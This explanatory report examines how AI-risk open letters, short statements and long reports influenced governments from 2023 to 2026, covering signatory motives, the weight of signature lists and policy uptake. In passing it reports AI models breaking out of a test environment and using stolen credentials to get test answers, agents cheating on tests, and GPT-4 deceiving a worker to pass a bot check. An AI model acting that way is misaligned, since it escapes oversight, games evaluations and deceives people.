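# Open letters, short statements and long reports on AI risk, and their effect on policymakers

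## What kinds of documents carry AI risk arguments to governments, and what counts as an effect?

Researchers, company staff and campaigners who think advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe have made their case to governments in single-sentence statements, open letters, stories that give dates for events in the near future, and reports of more than two hundred pages. Most of these texts concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and many raise extinction risk, the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. Their authors differ in standing and in what they want officials to do. Whether the form of a warning affects policy is hard to establish, but it matters to anyone deciding how to use a minute or an hour of a legislator's attention.

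### The argument in brief

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Engineers train such systems on data rather than writing them line by line, and they can observe the resulting behaviour but cannot fully explain it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* explains that a company can train a model on written goals and rules but cannot look inside it to confirm that the training worked. The resulting gap between what developers intended and what a system does is called misalignment. It is a nuisance in a weak system, but people who worry about extinction think that a system much more capable than its makers could act on the wrong goals and that nobody would be able to stop it. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter by current and former AI company employees, describes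 a range of harms that runs from inequality and misinformation to this outcome.

The problem gets worse if AI systems take over the work of designing their successors, because each generation might then build the next faster than people could check it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes this process, known as recursive self-improvement. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), whose signatories all work at frontier AI companies, states that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which is why the appeal goes to governments.

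People dispute each step. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as plausible that progress by 2030 will stall, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. People who accept the whole argument can still reach opposite conclusions. Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, agrees that nobody yet knows how to control systems much smarter than humans and concludes that the United States must secure its laboratories and stay ahead of China, while others conclude that everyone should stop.

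### The formats

A short statement asserts a position in one to a few sentences, gives little or no argument, and relies on the standing of the people who sign or say it. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It does not explain how AI might cause extinction or name a policy. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the organisers' preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. The statement relied on its signatories, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) opens with the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A short statement can also make a demand. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*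 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

An open letter is a signed public text, usually under two pages, that gives some reasons and asks someone to act. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), widely known as the pause letter, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, audits, and liability for harm. *Pacing the Frontier* belongs with the open letters, although its organisers call it a statement, because it gives reasons and asks a named government to act. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other organisations also signed an open letter to the leaders of the US Senate.

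A scenario is a narrative, with dates, of how AI development might unfold, written to make a forecast concrete. Planners in other fields have long used scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations cites Shell's energy scenarios and the UN climate panel's socio-economic pathways, which present several futures side by side. *AI 2027* follows one fictional company month by month and then splits into two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows. *AI 2027* states that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that it aims for predictive accuracy.

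A policy brief is a summary of evidence, usually two to four pages, written for officials or their staff. None of the best-known AI warnings is a policy brief, but the Future of Life Institute published a companion paper of policy recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause*, three weeks after the pause letter.

A long report sets out evidence, a forecast or recommendations over tens to hundreds of pages. The governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England mandated the *International AI Safety Report*. The 2026 edition has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the section on loss of control begins on page 76. The report is meant to help officials with what it calls the "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. *Situational Awareness*,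 another long report, is a forecast by one former OpenAI employee. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) put its length at 50,000 words.

| Document | Date | Length | Author or signatories | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (open letter) | 22 March 2023 | About 590 words | Future of Life Institute; 31,810 signatures | Laboratories to pause training of systems beyond GPT-4 for at least six months; failing that, a government moratorium |
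| *Statement on AI Risk* (short statement) | 30 May 2023 | 22 words | Center for AI Safety; signatories include Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Make extinction risk a global priority; no specific measure |
| *Situational Awareness* (long report) | June 2024 | 165 pages | Aschenbrenner | Tighter security at laboratories and US leadership over China; forecasts a government project by 2027 or 2028 |
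| *AI 2027* (scenario) | 3 April 2025 | About 15,000 words | AI Futures Project; five authors | None |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* (short statement) | 22 October 2025 | 30 words | Future of Life Institute; 134,015 signatures | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* (long report) | 3 February 2026 | 220 pages | Bengio and colleagues; over 100 experts contributed | None; the writers make no policy recommendations |
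| *Pacing the Frontier* (open letter) | 28 July 2026 | 157 words | 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies by 2 August | US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development |
| Letter to Senate leaders (open letter) | 16 September 2026 | About 490 words | Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations | Binding federal safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further |

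Signature totals depend on when they were counted. On the first day, the GitHub user akrolsmir copied the *Pacing the Frontier* list (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), which then had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Five days later, Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gave the total as 1,324. The *Statement on Superintelligence* had 71,390 signatures on its own site at one point, and the larger number in the table comes from the institute's later listing. That listing dates the statement to 22 September 2025, but Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October.

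The longer documents in this group do not call for more drastic action. The most drastic demand is 30 words long, and the longest document contains no demands.

### Four steps of policy uptake

Policy uptake is a government's use of a document. A useful scale for measuring it has four steps: attention, public statement, formal proposal and adopted rule.

Attention means that an official reads the document, mentions it or comes to an event about it. For example, the AI Futures Project runs a four-hour role-play of an AI race that starts from a point in its scenario, and its *About Us* page lists congressional staffers among past players. Their participation counts as attention, but it doesn't show whether they agreed with the forecast.

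An effect counts as a public statement when an official takes the document's position in public. Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, did so by signing the *Statement on AI Risk*. A formal proposal is a bill, an amendment, a draft regulation or a text for negotiation. For *Pacing the Frontier*, a bill instructing a federal agency to work with other countries on ways to verify a slowdown would count as a formal proposal, but a speech in favour of such a bill would not.

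An adopted rule binds someone. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September 2026 asked for independent audits of frontier models, and it would reach this step on that request if Congress passed a statute requiring them. Voluntary commitments by AI companies would not count. The coalition complained that these go only as far as the companies allow.

A record of a document's effect needs to specify which requests a government took up, not just whether it "adopted" the document. For example, ministers could create an AI regulator, as the signatories of the pause letter asked, but ignore the pause itself.

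A document can have many effects on the lower steps without having any on the higher ones. Six weeks after *Pacing the Frontier*, Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026) reported criticism of Congress for failing to act on insiders' warnings. Organisers have reason to emphasise attention, which is easy to get and count. A year after the pause letter, Aguirre wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024), for the institute behind the letter, that it had started a global debate and made headlines around the world. Both claims may well be right, but they concern attention rather than rules.

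### Why cause is hard to show

A legislature could adopt a rule that matches a letter's request word for word even if the letter made no difference. The letter's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe the latter.

Timing is one obstacle to measuring a warning's effect, because people tend to publish warnings when interest is already high. About a week before *Pacing the Frontier* came out, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in search of the answers to their test. By then, Nolan reports, the Trump administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributed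 the momentum for a slowdown to a summer of unsettling leaps in capability. If Congress had passed a bill in August, any of these could have been a cause, as could the letter. Events that alarm legislators also persuade employees to sign, so signatures and legislation could increase together even if no legislator read the letter.

Documents also often appear close together, and sometimes they argue for different things. On 24 July 2026, by Willison's account, Microsoft and a large group of other companies published a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic responded with its own position three days later, and *Pacing the Frontier* was published the day after that. OpenAI signed the open-weights letter and also endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*. Within about two weeks in September, state legislators issued a joint statement, an Anthropic researcher resigned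 and warned that AI companies were gambling with lives, and the coalition sent its letter to the Senate. The coalition cited both the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers' accounts as grounds for action. Fortune (2026) also combined several causes, describing OpenAI and Anthropic as taking steps to pause training while they investigated the incidents, partly in response to the mounting concern. That description doesn't show how much the July letter contributed.

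A politician's own account is limited evidence of a document's effect, since politicians cite what suits them. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) gives recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies as the reason for renewed urgency. The legislators had already sponsored frontier AI laws, so the incidents probably do not explain why they wanted regulation in the first place, though they may explain why they spoke up that week. Politicians who have already made up their minds can cite a famous letter in the same way. Accounts can also understate a document's effect, because an official may take an idea from a report and never mention the source.

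Finally, comparing famous documents, however many, cannot isolate the effect of length, because the documents differ in other ways too. Suppose *Pacing the Frontier*, at 157 words, led to legislation and *Situational Awareness*, at 165 pages, did not. Length could account for the result, but so could several other differences. More than a thousand current employees signed the letter, while one former employee, Aschenbrenner, wrote the essays. The two appeared two years apart, and the letter made a modest, specific request while the essays offered a sweeping forecast. Some of these differences also depend on one another. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, judged that the organisers had been less explicit about existential threats in order to get more signatories, and more senior ones.

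### Evidence that would separate the causes

Dated records can at least rule out some claims that a document influenced policy. If a senator's staff had a draft bill in June, a letter published in July did not inspire it, though the letter may have helped the bill advance. Emails, meeting calendars and successive drafts are much better evidence than recollections, because people tend to remember events as neater than they were. The strongest evidence would be a record of an official changing position soon after reading a document, against their party's wishes and with no AI incident in the news that week.

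Borrowed wording is stronger evidence, provided the phrase is distinctive and the document is its source. If a bill mentioned tools to "deliberately pace" AI development, its drafters might have taken the phrase from *Pacing the Frontier*, or from research Anthropic had already published in June 2026, which, in Nolan's summary, made the point about lacking tools to deliberately pace the acceleration. Even a clear case of copying shows only where the language came from, because the legislators may have decided to act before they borrowed it.

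Randomised trials test the effect of format most directly. A researcher takes one argument, one author and one request, writes a short version and a long version, and randomly assigns officials to receive one of them. With enough officials, the two groups will be alike on average in party, prior beliefs and exposure to the news, so a reliable difference in their responses must come from the version they received. A trial can record whether an official opens a message, changes an opinion or asks for a meeting. It can hardly measure the effect on the outcome that matters, which is whether a country passes a law, because a law depends on many people who read one another's letters and talk to one another, and there is only one legislature to observe.

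## What can a short statement convey, and why do people sign it?

Between March 2023 and October 2025, two American non-profits published three signed warnings about AI that were roughly 590, 22 and 30 words long. The organisers chose those lengths deliberately, and their choice affected who would sign, how much a legislator could learn from the signatures and what anyone in government could do with the text.

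### Three texts compared

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter is the only one of the three that contains an argument. It begins by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and cites twelve books and papers in a footnote. It describes laboratories as locked in an "out-of-control race" and asks four questions, about propaganda, the loss of fulfilling jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control of civilisation. It then quotes OpenAI, which had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth of computing power. The letter agrees and says that point has come. Its requests start with a public and verifiable pause and end with seven governance measures, including watermarks on synthetic content and public money for safety research.

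The sentence that the Center for AI Safety published two months later makes a single claim, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Signatories do not have to say how likely extinction is or when it might happen, so someone who puts the chance at 1% can sign alongside someone who puts it at 50%.

The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* contains only a call for a prohibition and two conditions for lifting it. The reasons are in a separate paragraph of about 90 words, three times as long as the statement. In it, the Future of Life Institute notes that leading companies intend to build superintelligence within the coming decade, and lists worries ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to extinction. That paragraph also defines superintelligence, so a newspaper that prints only the statement leaves out the definition of what would be prohibited.

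Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told the New York Times that he wanted the 22-word statement to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about the specific risks or remedies (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). He said a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He also wanted to correct the belief, common even among AI researchers, that only a handful of people worried about catastrophe. He said many worried in private, and he called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders.

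The organisers call this aim "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. A researcher who privately fears extinction may keep quiet if she thinks her colleagues would find the idea ridiculous. Speaking up is less risky once she sees their names on a list. The Future of Life Institute used the same term for its 2025 text, in reference to people who oppose a rush to superintelligence. On this account, readers of a short statement learn mainly about people's opinions and very little about AI.

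### What each clause costs

An organiser can make a claim that most potential signatories accept more useful by adding a cause, a deadline or a policy, but each addition is something they might reject. If each clause put off 5% of the remaining signatories, for example, ten clauses would leave about 60% of the original pool. The losses would be worse if the best-known people were the most likely to be put off.

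The pause letter drew objections from both sides. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it lacked technical nuance, but he later signed the 22-word statement (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, wrote in TIME that he had not signed the letter because it understated the danger and was "asking for too little to solve it". Roose noted that few people from the leading laboratories signed the letter, but the heads of three of those laboratories signed the shorter statement in May. They may have signed because the statement did not ask their companies to stop anything, although public concern had also grown in the intervening two months.

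The institute's 2025 statement again included a demand. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the launch announcement, names none of those three executives among the notable signatories. It does name people who rarely sign anything together, including Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; evangelical leaders; an AI adviser to the Pope; and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

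People signed the statement for very different reasons. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and serves advertisements. The evangelical leader Walter Kim wanted "morally informed parameters", and the computer scientist Stuart Russell said he was simply asking for adequate safety measures. The statement gave none of these reasons, so people could support its request without agreeing on why. If it had given one, it might have lost signatories who had other reasons.

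A clause that looks like a concession can put someone off. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected to the 2025 statement chiefly because of its conditions for lifting the ban. He did not see how existing research could continue under a rule that demanded safety first, and he said he would have kept quiet about a statement that simply said nobody should ever build superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had assumed the conditions were meant to win over people like Ball.

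A short statement keeps signatures by leaving out clauses that officials need. Suppose a senator reads the 22-word statement, agrees with it and asks an aide to draft a bill. The aide has a topic and a level of urgency, but must find everything else elsewhere. With the pause letter, the aide could start work on liability for AI-caused harm or on tracking large pools of computing power. But the letter's central request also needed more detail, because an inspector can't measure whether a system is "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy and setting a threshold.

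The 2025 demand raises harder drafting questions. Someone would have to decide which systems might become superintelligent, who speaks for the scientific consensus, and whether a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature counts as public buy-in. Ball complained that a version detailed enough to enforce would not be pleasant to sign. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour rules are much easier to put into practice. Each point seems right to me for a different stage, Tegmark's for calling for a ban and Ball's for putting one into practice.

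 A campaign can settle on a goal before it settles the definitions, but a bill cannot.

Organisers can reduce the trade-off by also publishing a longer document for readers who want details, as the Future of Life Institute did with its policy paper in April 2023. But signing the letter did not mean endorsing the paper, so an official who takes a measure from the paper cannot claim the signatories' support.

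### Why people signed the pause letter

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, asked some of the first signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory associated with MIT, sending 143 messages in all. Of the 37 people who responded (about 26%), 21 spoke with the students and the others filled in questionnaires. Respondents included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives, on five continents.

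Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Nor, according to Struckman and Kupiec, did "a large majority" envision the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. They give no count, and their questionnaire had no question about extinction, so the finding rests on interviews and written comments. Some respondents did fear extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind would be enough reason not to build more powerful systems. But the computer scientist Moshe Vardi said that "doomsday is not upon us" and wanted to deal with present dangers.

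Vardi also said he "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter he had signed. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons were wrong, but saw that the main signatories gave the letter a chance of public impact. One anonymous respondent had not read all of it. These signatories all believed that companies were moving too fast and wanted to get someone's attention. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, hoped the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. The roboticist Alan Winfield had regulators in mind, and thought a thousand signatures would make no difference by themselves.

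The study has obvious weaknesses, most of which Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge. It was coursework, the sample was tiny, and three quarters of the people they approached did not take part. Signatories with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves. Most of the interviews were in late April and early May, after a month of public argument over the letter, when some signatories may have wanted to distance themselves from it. The sample came from the earliest signatories, many of whom the institute had approached personally, so it is weak evidence about the tens of thousands who signed later.

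Still, a few dozen candid answers are enough to make clear that a signature showed that the signer thought adding their name would do more good than withholding it. An official could not take it as support for a six-month pause, still less as a forecast of extinction. The answers also complicate the trade-off between adding clauses and attracting signatories, because people evidently do sign texts they partly reject. A longer letter may therefore keep a signatory who disagrees with parts of it, but the signature is then weaker evidence of what that person believes. The 22-word statement leaves less room for this because it makes only one claim.

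### How much 350 signatures weigh

More than 350 people had signed the extinction statement when it appeared. Experts who read the same papers, work at the same companies and trust the same colleagues tend to make the same mistakes, so an official who treats each signature as a separate expert judgement may give the total too much weight. Some signatories probably had these ties, given how the statement spread. Roose reports that the organisers first showed it to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, and that it then reached several major laboratories, where some employees signed.

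A standard formula from statistics shows how much this matters. Suppose *n* people each estimate the danger, all are equally reliable, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. If one person's estimate has variance σ², the average of all *n* has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The average of *m* fully independent estimates has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judgements to which the group is equivalent:

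*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The values of ρ below are illustrative, not measurements of AI researchers.

| Signatures | Independent equivalent if ρ = 0.3 | Independent equivalent if ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 6.9 |
| 350 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| 700 | 3.3 | 19.5 |

If the correlation ρ between signatories' errors is 0.3, the first ten signatures provide most of the evidence, and a list of any length is equivalent to at most 1/ρ, or about 3.3, independent judgements. Doubling the list from 350 to 700 adds about a hundredth of one independent judgement. If the second 350 instead come from a different field, so that their errors correlate at 0.3 with one another but only at 0.1 with those of the first group, the total rises to about 5, so adding a different kind of signatory helps far more than adding more of the same kind.

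The organisers seem to have understood this, as the Center for AI Safety's press release drew attention to professors from Chinese universities and to scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. The lists of signatories also overlap. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed all three texts, so a reader who treats the texts as separate warnings counts both men three times.

The formula assumes that everyone is equally well informed, and the signatories of the 2025 list plainly are not. Any mistakes Prince Harry makes about machine learning may well be independent of Hinton's, but his signature adds little to anyone's estimate of whether engineers can control superintelligence. It may be better evidence of whether the public would accept a ban. Bannon's name could be more useful than those of another hundred computer scientists to a legislator who wonders whether she can safely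 raise the subject in her party. The tens of thousands of other names on the list, 5,000 of which the campaign group Ekō gathered through its own copy of the petition, are also better evidence of popular support than of danger.

### The objection that the texts offer no evidence

Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, responded to the pause letter as soon as it became public. In *The Sky Is Not Falling*, he wrote that AI critics had "no evidence" that advanced language models posed an unprecedented existential risk, and that the greater danger was slow adoption. His colleague Hodan Omaar said in TechTarget's *Effort to pause AI development lands with thud in Washington* that the letter's scenarios were far from the practical realities of language models.

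The think tank's parent organisation, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), made a similar case against the 22-word statement. In ITIF's *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023), David Moschella objected that the statement made two frightening analogies and didn't mention AI's benefits. He thought climate change was a better comparison, because fossil fuels are also useful and their harms build up gradually. When he listened to signatories explain themselves in broadcast interviews, he heard only familiar fears.

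The Future of Life Institute replied in its FAQ that many leading scientists thought AI could come to rival the best humans at almost any task. It conceded that "perhaps we, and many others, are wrong", but argued that the consequences would be profound if they were right. As examples, it cited 2022 research showing that a model for designing medicines could propose biochemical weapons, and OpenAI's documentation that GPT-4 could trick a worker into solving a test meant to keep bots out. These cases of misuse and deception make loss of control easier to imagine, but they don't show that it is likely.

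Castro's "no evidence" is too strong for a letter with twelve references in its first footnote, though a list of titles is hardly an argument, and some of the researchers it cites criticised the letter as overstated. Moschella describes the 22-word sentence accurately, but he made an unsupported forecast of his own, that machine intelligence surpassing that of humans "won't happen for a very long time, if ever". Neither side could settle the matter in a page. The signatures are evidence that informed people are worried, which is a reason for an official to look into the subject but not a basis for any particular conclusion.

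### False names

A text that depends on its signatories is vulnerable to fake signatures. Before the pause letter's press embargo ended, its list of signatories included Altman, Bill Gates and the rapper Ja Rule. Altman's signature would have meant that he was asking his own company to stop training its next model. Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, told Pirate Wires that the Altman and Gates signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened its checks. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, drawing on The Guardian, also listed Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun among the fake signatures. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly opposed the letter.

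The institute explained that someone had shared the letter on social media too early, and that people had maliciously added names before it was ready. By the end of March, the institute was vouching for the signatories at the top of the list, but not for the thousands below them.

The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signatory of the extinction statement by email or through personal contact, which is practical for a few hundred people but laborious for tens of thousands. If signatories' judgements overlap as much as the illustration above supposes, an organiser who wants to convey expert opinion loses very little by keeping the list short enough to check.

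### A letter from people who did the work

When critics asked whether scientists had ever paused research like this before, the Future of Life Institute pointed to the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The conference grew out of a one-page letter that the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published in *Science* in July 1974. They asked scientists around the world to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting.

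Berg's group conceded that they were judging potential rather than demonstrated risk, so Castro's objection would have applied to them too. But they were asking for restraint in their own field, so a rival could hardly accuse them of trying to hold others back while they carried on. Two of the signatories, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had pioneered the technique a year earlier, and Berg had already put off an experiment that would have placed DNA from a tumour virus in gut bacteria. Their letter was a costly signal, a statement that is more believable because the speaker loses money, position or reputation by making it.

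Neither of the 2023 texts committed companies that train frontier models to change what they were doing. The pause letter asked a few such companies to stop, but most of its signatories did not train these models themselves. Executives who ran such companies signed the extinction statement, but they promised nothing and kept building. Hinton's signature on the statement was stronger evidence of concern, because he had left his job at Google the same month, he said, to speak more freely about the dangers.

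Berg and his colleagues also had an easier task. Few laboratories could do the experiments, many of them relied on public grants, and no company had a product to protect. Scientists at the Asilomar meeting replaced the moratorium with safety rules after about seven months, and the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976. Like the 1974 group, the AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 worked on the technology themselves, but they asked a government to act and did not pledge to stop their own work.

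## What did governments do after the open letters of 2023 and 2025?

No government adopted the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in March 2023, but governments did adopt rules that resemble some of the letter's smaller requests. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement almost word for word, and Britain held the first international summit on AI safety that November. It is harder to tell how much of this the letters caused. The order of events doesn't fit the simplest explanation of the British summit, which is that the letters prompted it.

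### Washington and Brussels

At first, the White House and US lawmakers generally did not acknowledge the pause letter, TechTarget found in the week it became public. Senator Gary Peters, who had led a hearing on AI risks earlier that month, had not commented. When the letter came up at a White House briefing, the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, said the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights already addressed a number of the issues. The blueprint was voluntary guidance from the previous year. It mostly covered harms such as biased algorithms and did not mention halting the training of large models. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought the signatories were wrong to assume that AI needed a fundamentally new regime, and wanted governments to upgrade the efforts they had already started.

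The European reply was more substantial. On 17 April, twelve members of the European Parliament published their own open letter, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). All twelve were working on the EU's AI legislation, according to The Hindu's *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023). They shared some of the pause letter's concerns but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". They said they agreed with its core message, which they took to be that powerful AI needed significant political attention, although the pause letter's main request was a moratorium. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members steering the AI Act through the Parliament, told reporters that the call for a pause was "unnecessarily alarmist", Fox News reported.

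The twelve promised to add rules to the AI Act for foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. They also called on von der Leyen and President Biden to convene a global summit. The Parliament included such rules in its negotiating position in June, and the final Act of 2024 obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents. These obligations overlap with the pause letter's requests for oversight and audits. But EU member governments had already added provisions on general-purpose AI to their own draft in December 2022, and the twelve wrote that the public arrival and rapid improvement of powerful AI had "prompted us to pause and reflect on our work". The pause letter may have strengthened the case for these rules, but work on them had begun before it.

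US senators discussed extinction in spring 2023, before the extinction statement came out. On 16 May, Richard Blumenthal, who chaired a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, read Sam Altman a line Altman had written in 2015, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs. In July, the subcommittee heard from Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had all signed the extinction statement by then. Their selection is evidence that the subcommittee was paying attention to the statement, though each was prominent enough to be invited without having signed it.

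Biden went further in October, with an executive order that required companies to report very large training runs and computing clusters to the government. This matched a request in the pause letter, which had asked for tracking of large pools of computing power. The order remained in force until Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. The letters weren't the only possible influence on Biden. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had grown more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain.

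### From a white paper to Bletchley Park

In March 2023 the British government treated AI mainly as a source of growth. Its white paper on AI regulation, published on 29 March, mentioned existential risk only in passing and proposed no new law. Ministers had promised a taskforce on foundation models earlier that month, before the pause letter, and they gave it £100 million in April.

On 24 May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The joint statement in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) lists disinformation, national security and "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement six days later. Sunak responded that he was "looking very carefully" at the risk, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. On 7 June, his government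 announced the summit.

Leaders who had not signed the statement then repeated its wording. In her *2023 State of the Union Address* on 13 September, von der Leyen quoted the full sentence and credited it to hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts. She then called for a global panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel, as ANSA (2023) reported. The statement proposes no policy, so she could add her own without contradicting any signatory. On 26 October, a week before the summit, Sunak said in a speech that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as LBC reported in *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023).

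TIME reported that the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not use the word "extinction". In *On the UK Summit*, the blogger Zvi counted China's signature as an achievement but complained that the declaration neglected existential risk. Quartz reported that the summit also produced a deal to vet companies' models before release and an agreement to set up an expert panel. It noted that Britain still had no plans for specific AI legislation.

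Sunak also turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, which is hard to place on the scale of policy uptake. It was more than a proposal, because the government spent money on it, but the institute had no power to compel anyone. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that officials asked the companies for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. The companies would not consider it, and the government dropped the request once officials realised they could run their tests through a chat interface. Officials concluded that it was better to keep the companies friendly than to antagonise them.

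| Date | Event | Link to a letter | Step reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2023 | White House answers a question about the pause letter | Direct | Attention |
| 17 April 2023 | Twelve MEPs reply and call for a summit | Direct | Public statement |
| 16 May 2023 | Senators question Altman about extinction | None apparent | Attention |
| 24 May 2023 | Sunak discusses existential threats with company heads | Unclear | Attention |
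| 7 June 2023 | Britain announces the summit | Unclear | Public statement |
| 13 September 2023 | Von der Leyen quotes the extinction statement | Direct | Public statement |
| 26 October 2023 | Sunak repeats the extinction statement | Direct | Public statement |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden orders companies to report large training runs | Resembles a request in the pause letter | Adopted rule, revoked in 2025 |
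| 1 November 2023 | Governments sign the Bletchley Declaration | Similar theme, softer wording | Public statement |
| November 2023 | Britain sets up the AI Safety Institute | Unclear | Funded body without legal powers |
| 2024 | EU adopts the AI Act | Resembles requests in the pause letter | Adopted rule |

### What moved the British government?

TIME's 2025 article has the most direct account of Sunak's motives, from two people with knowledge of the Downing Street meeting. They said that after polite talk about economic opportunities, Sunak surprised the company heads by asking why they had signed a declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war. He then invited them to a summit Britain was planning for November, and got them to agree to give his government access to their latest models before release.

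But the meeting took place on 24 May, six days before the extinction statement came out. The company heads may already have signed it, since the organisers collected names before publication, and somebody may have told Sunak. Or the two sources, speaking more than a year and a half later, may have merged two conversations. The government's record of the meeting mentions "international collaboration" but neither a statement nor a summit. If TIME's sources are right about the invitation, Britain was planning its summit before the statement was public, so the publicity could not have influenced Sunak, though an advance copy could have.

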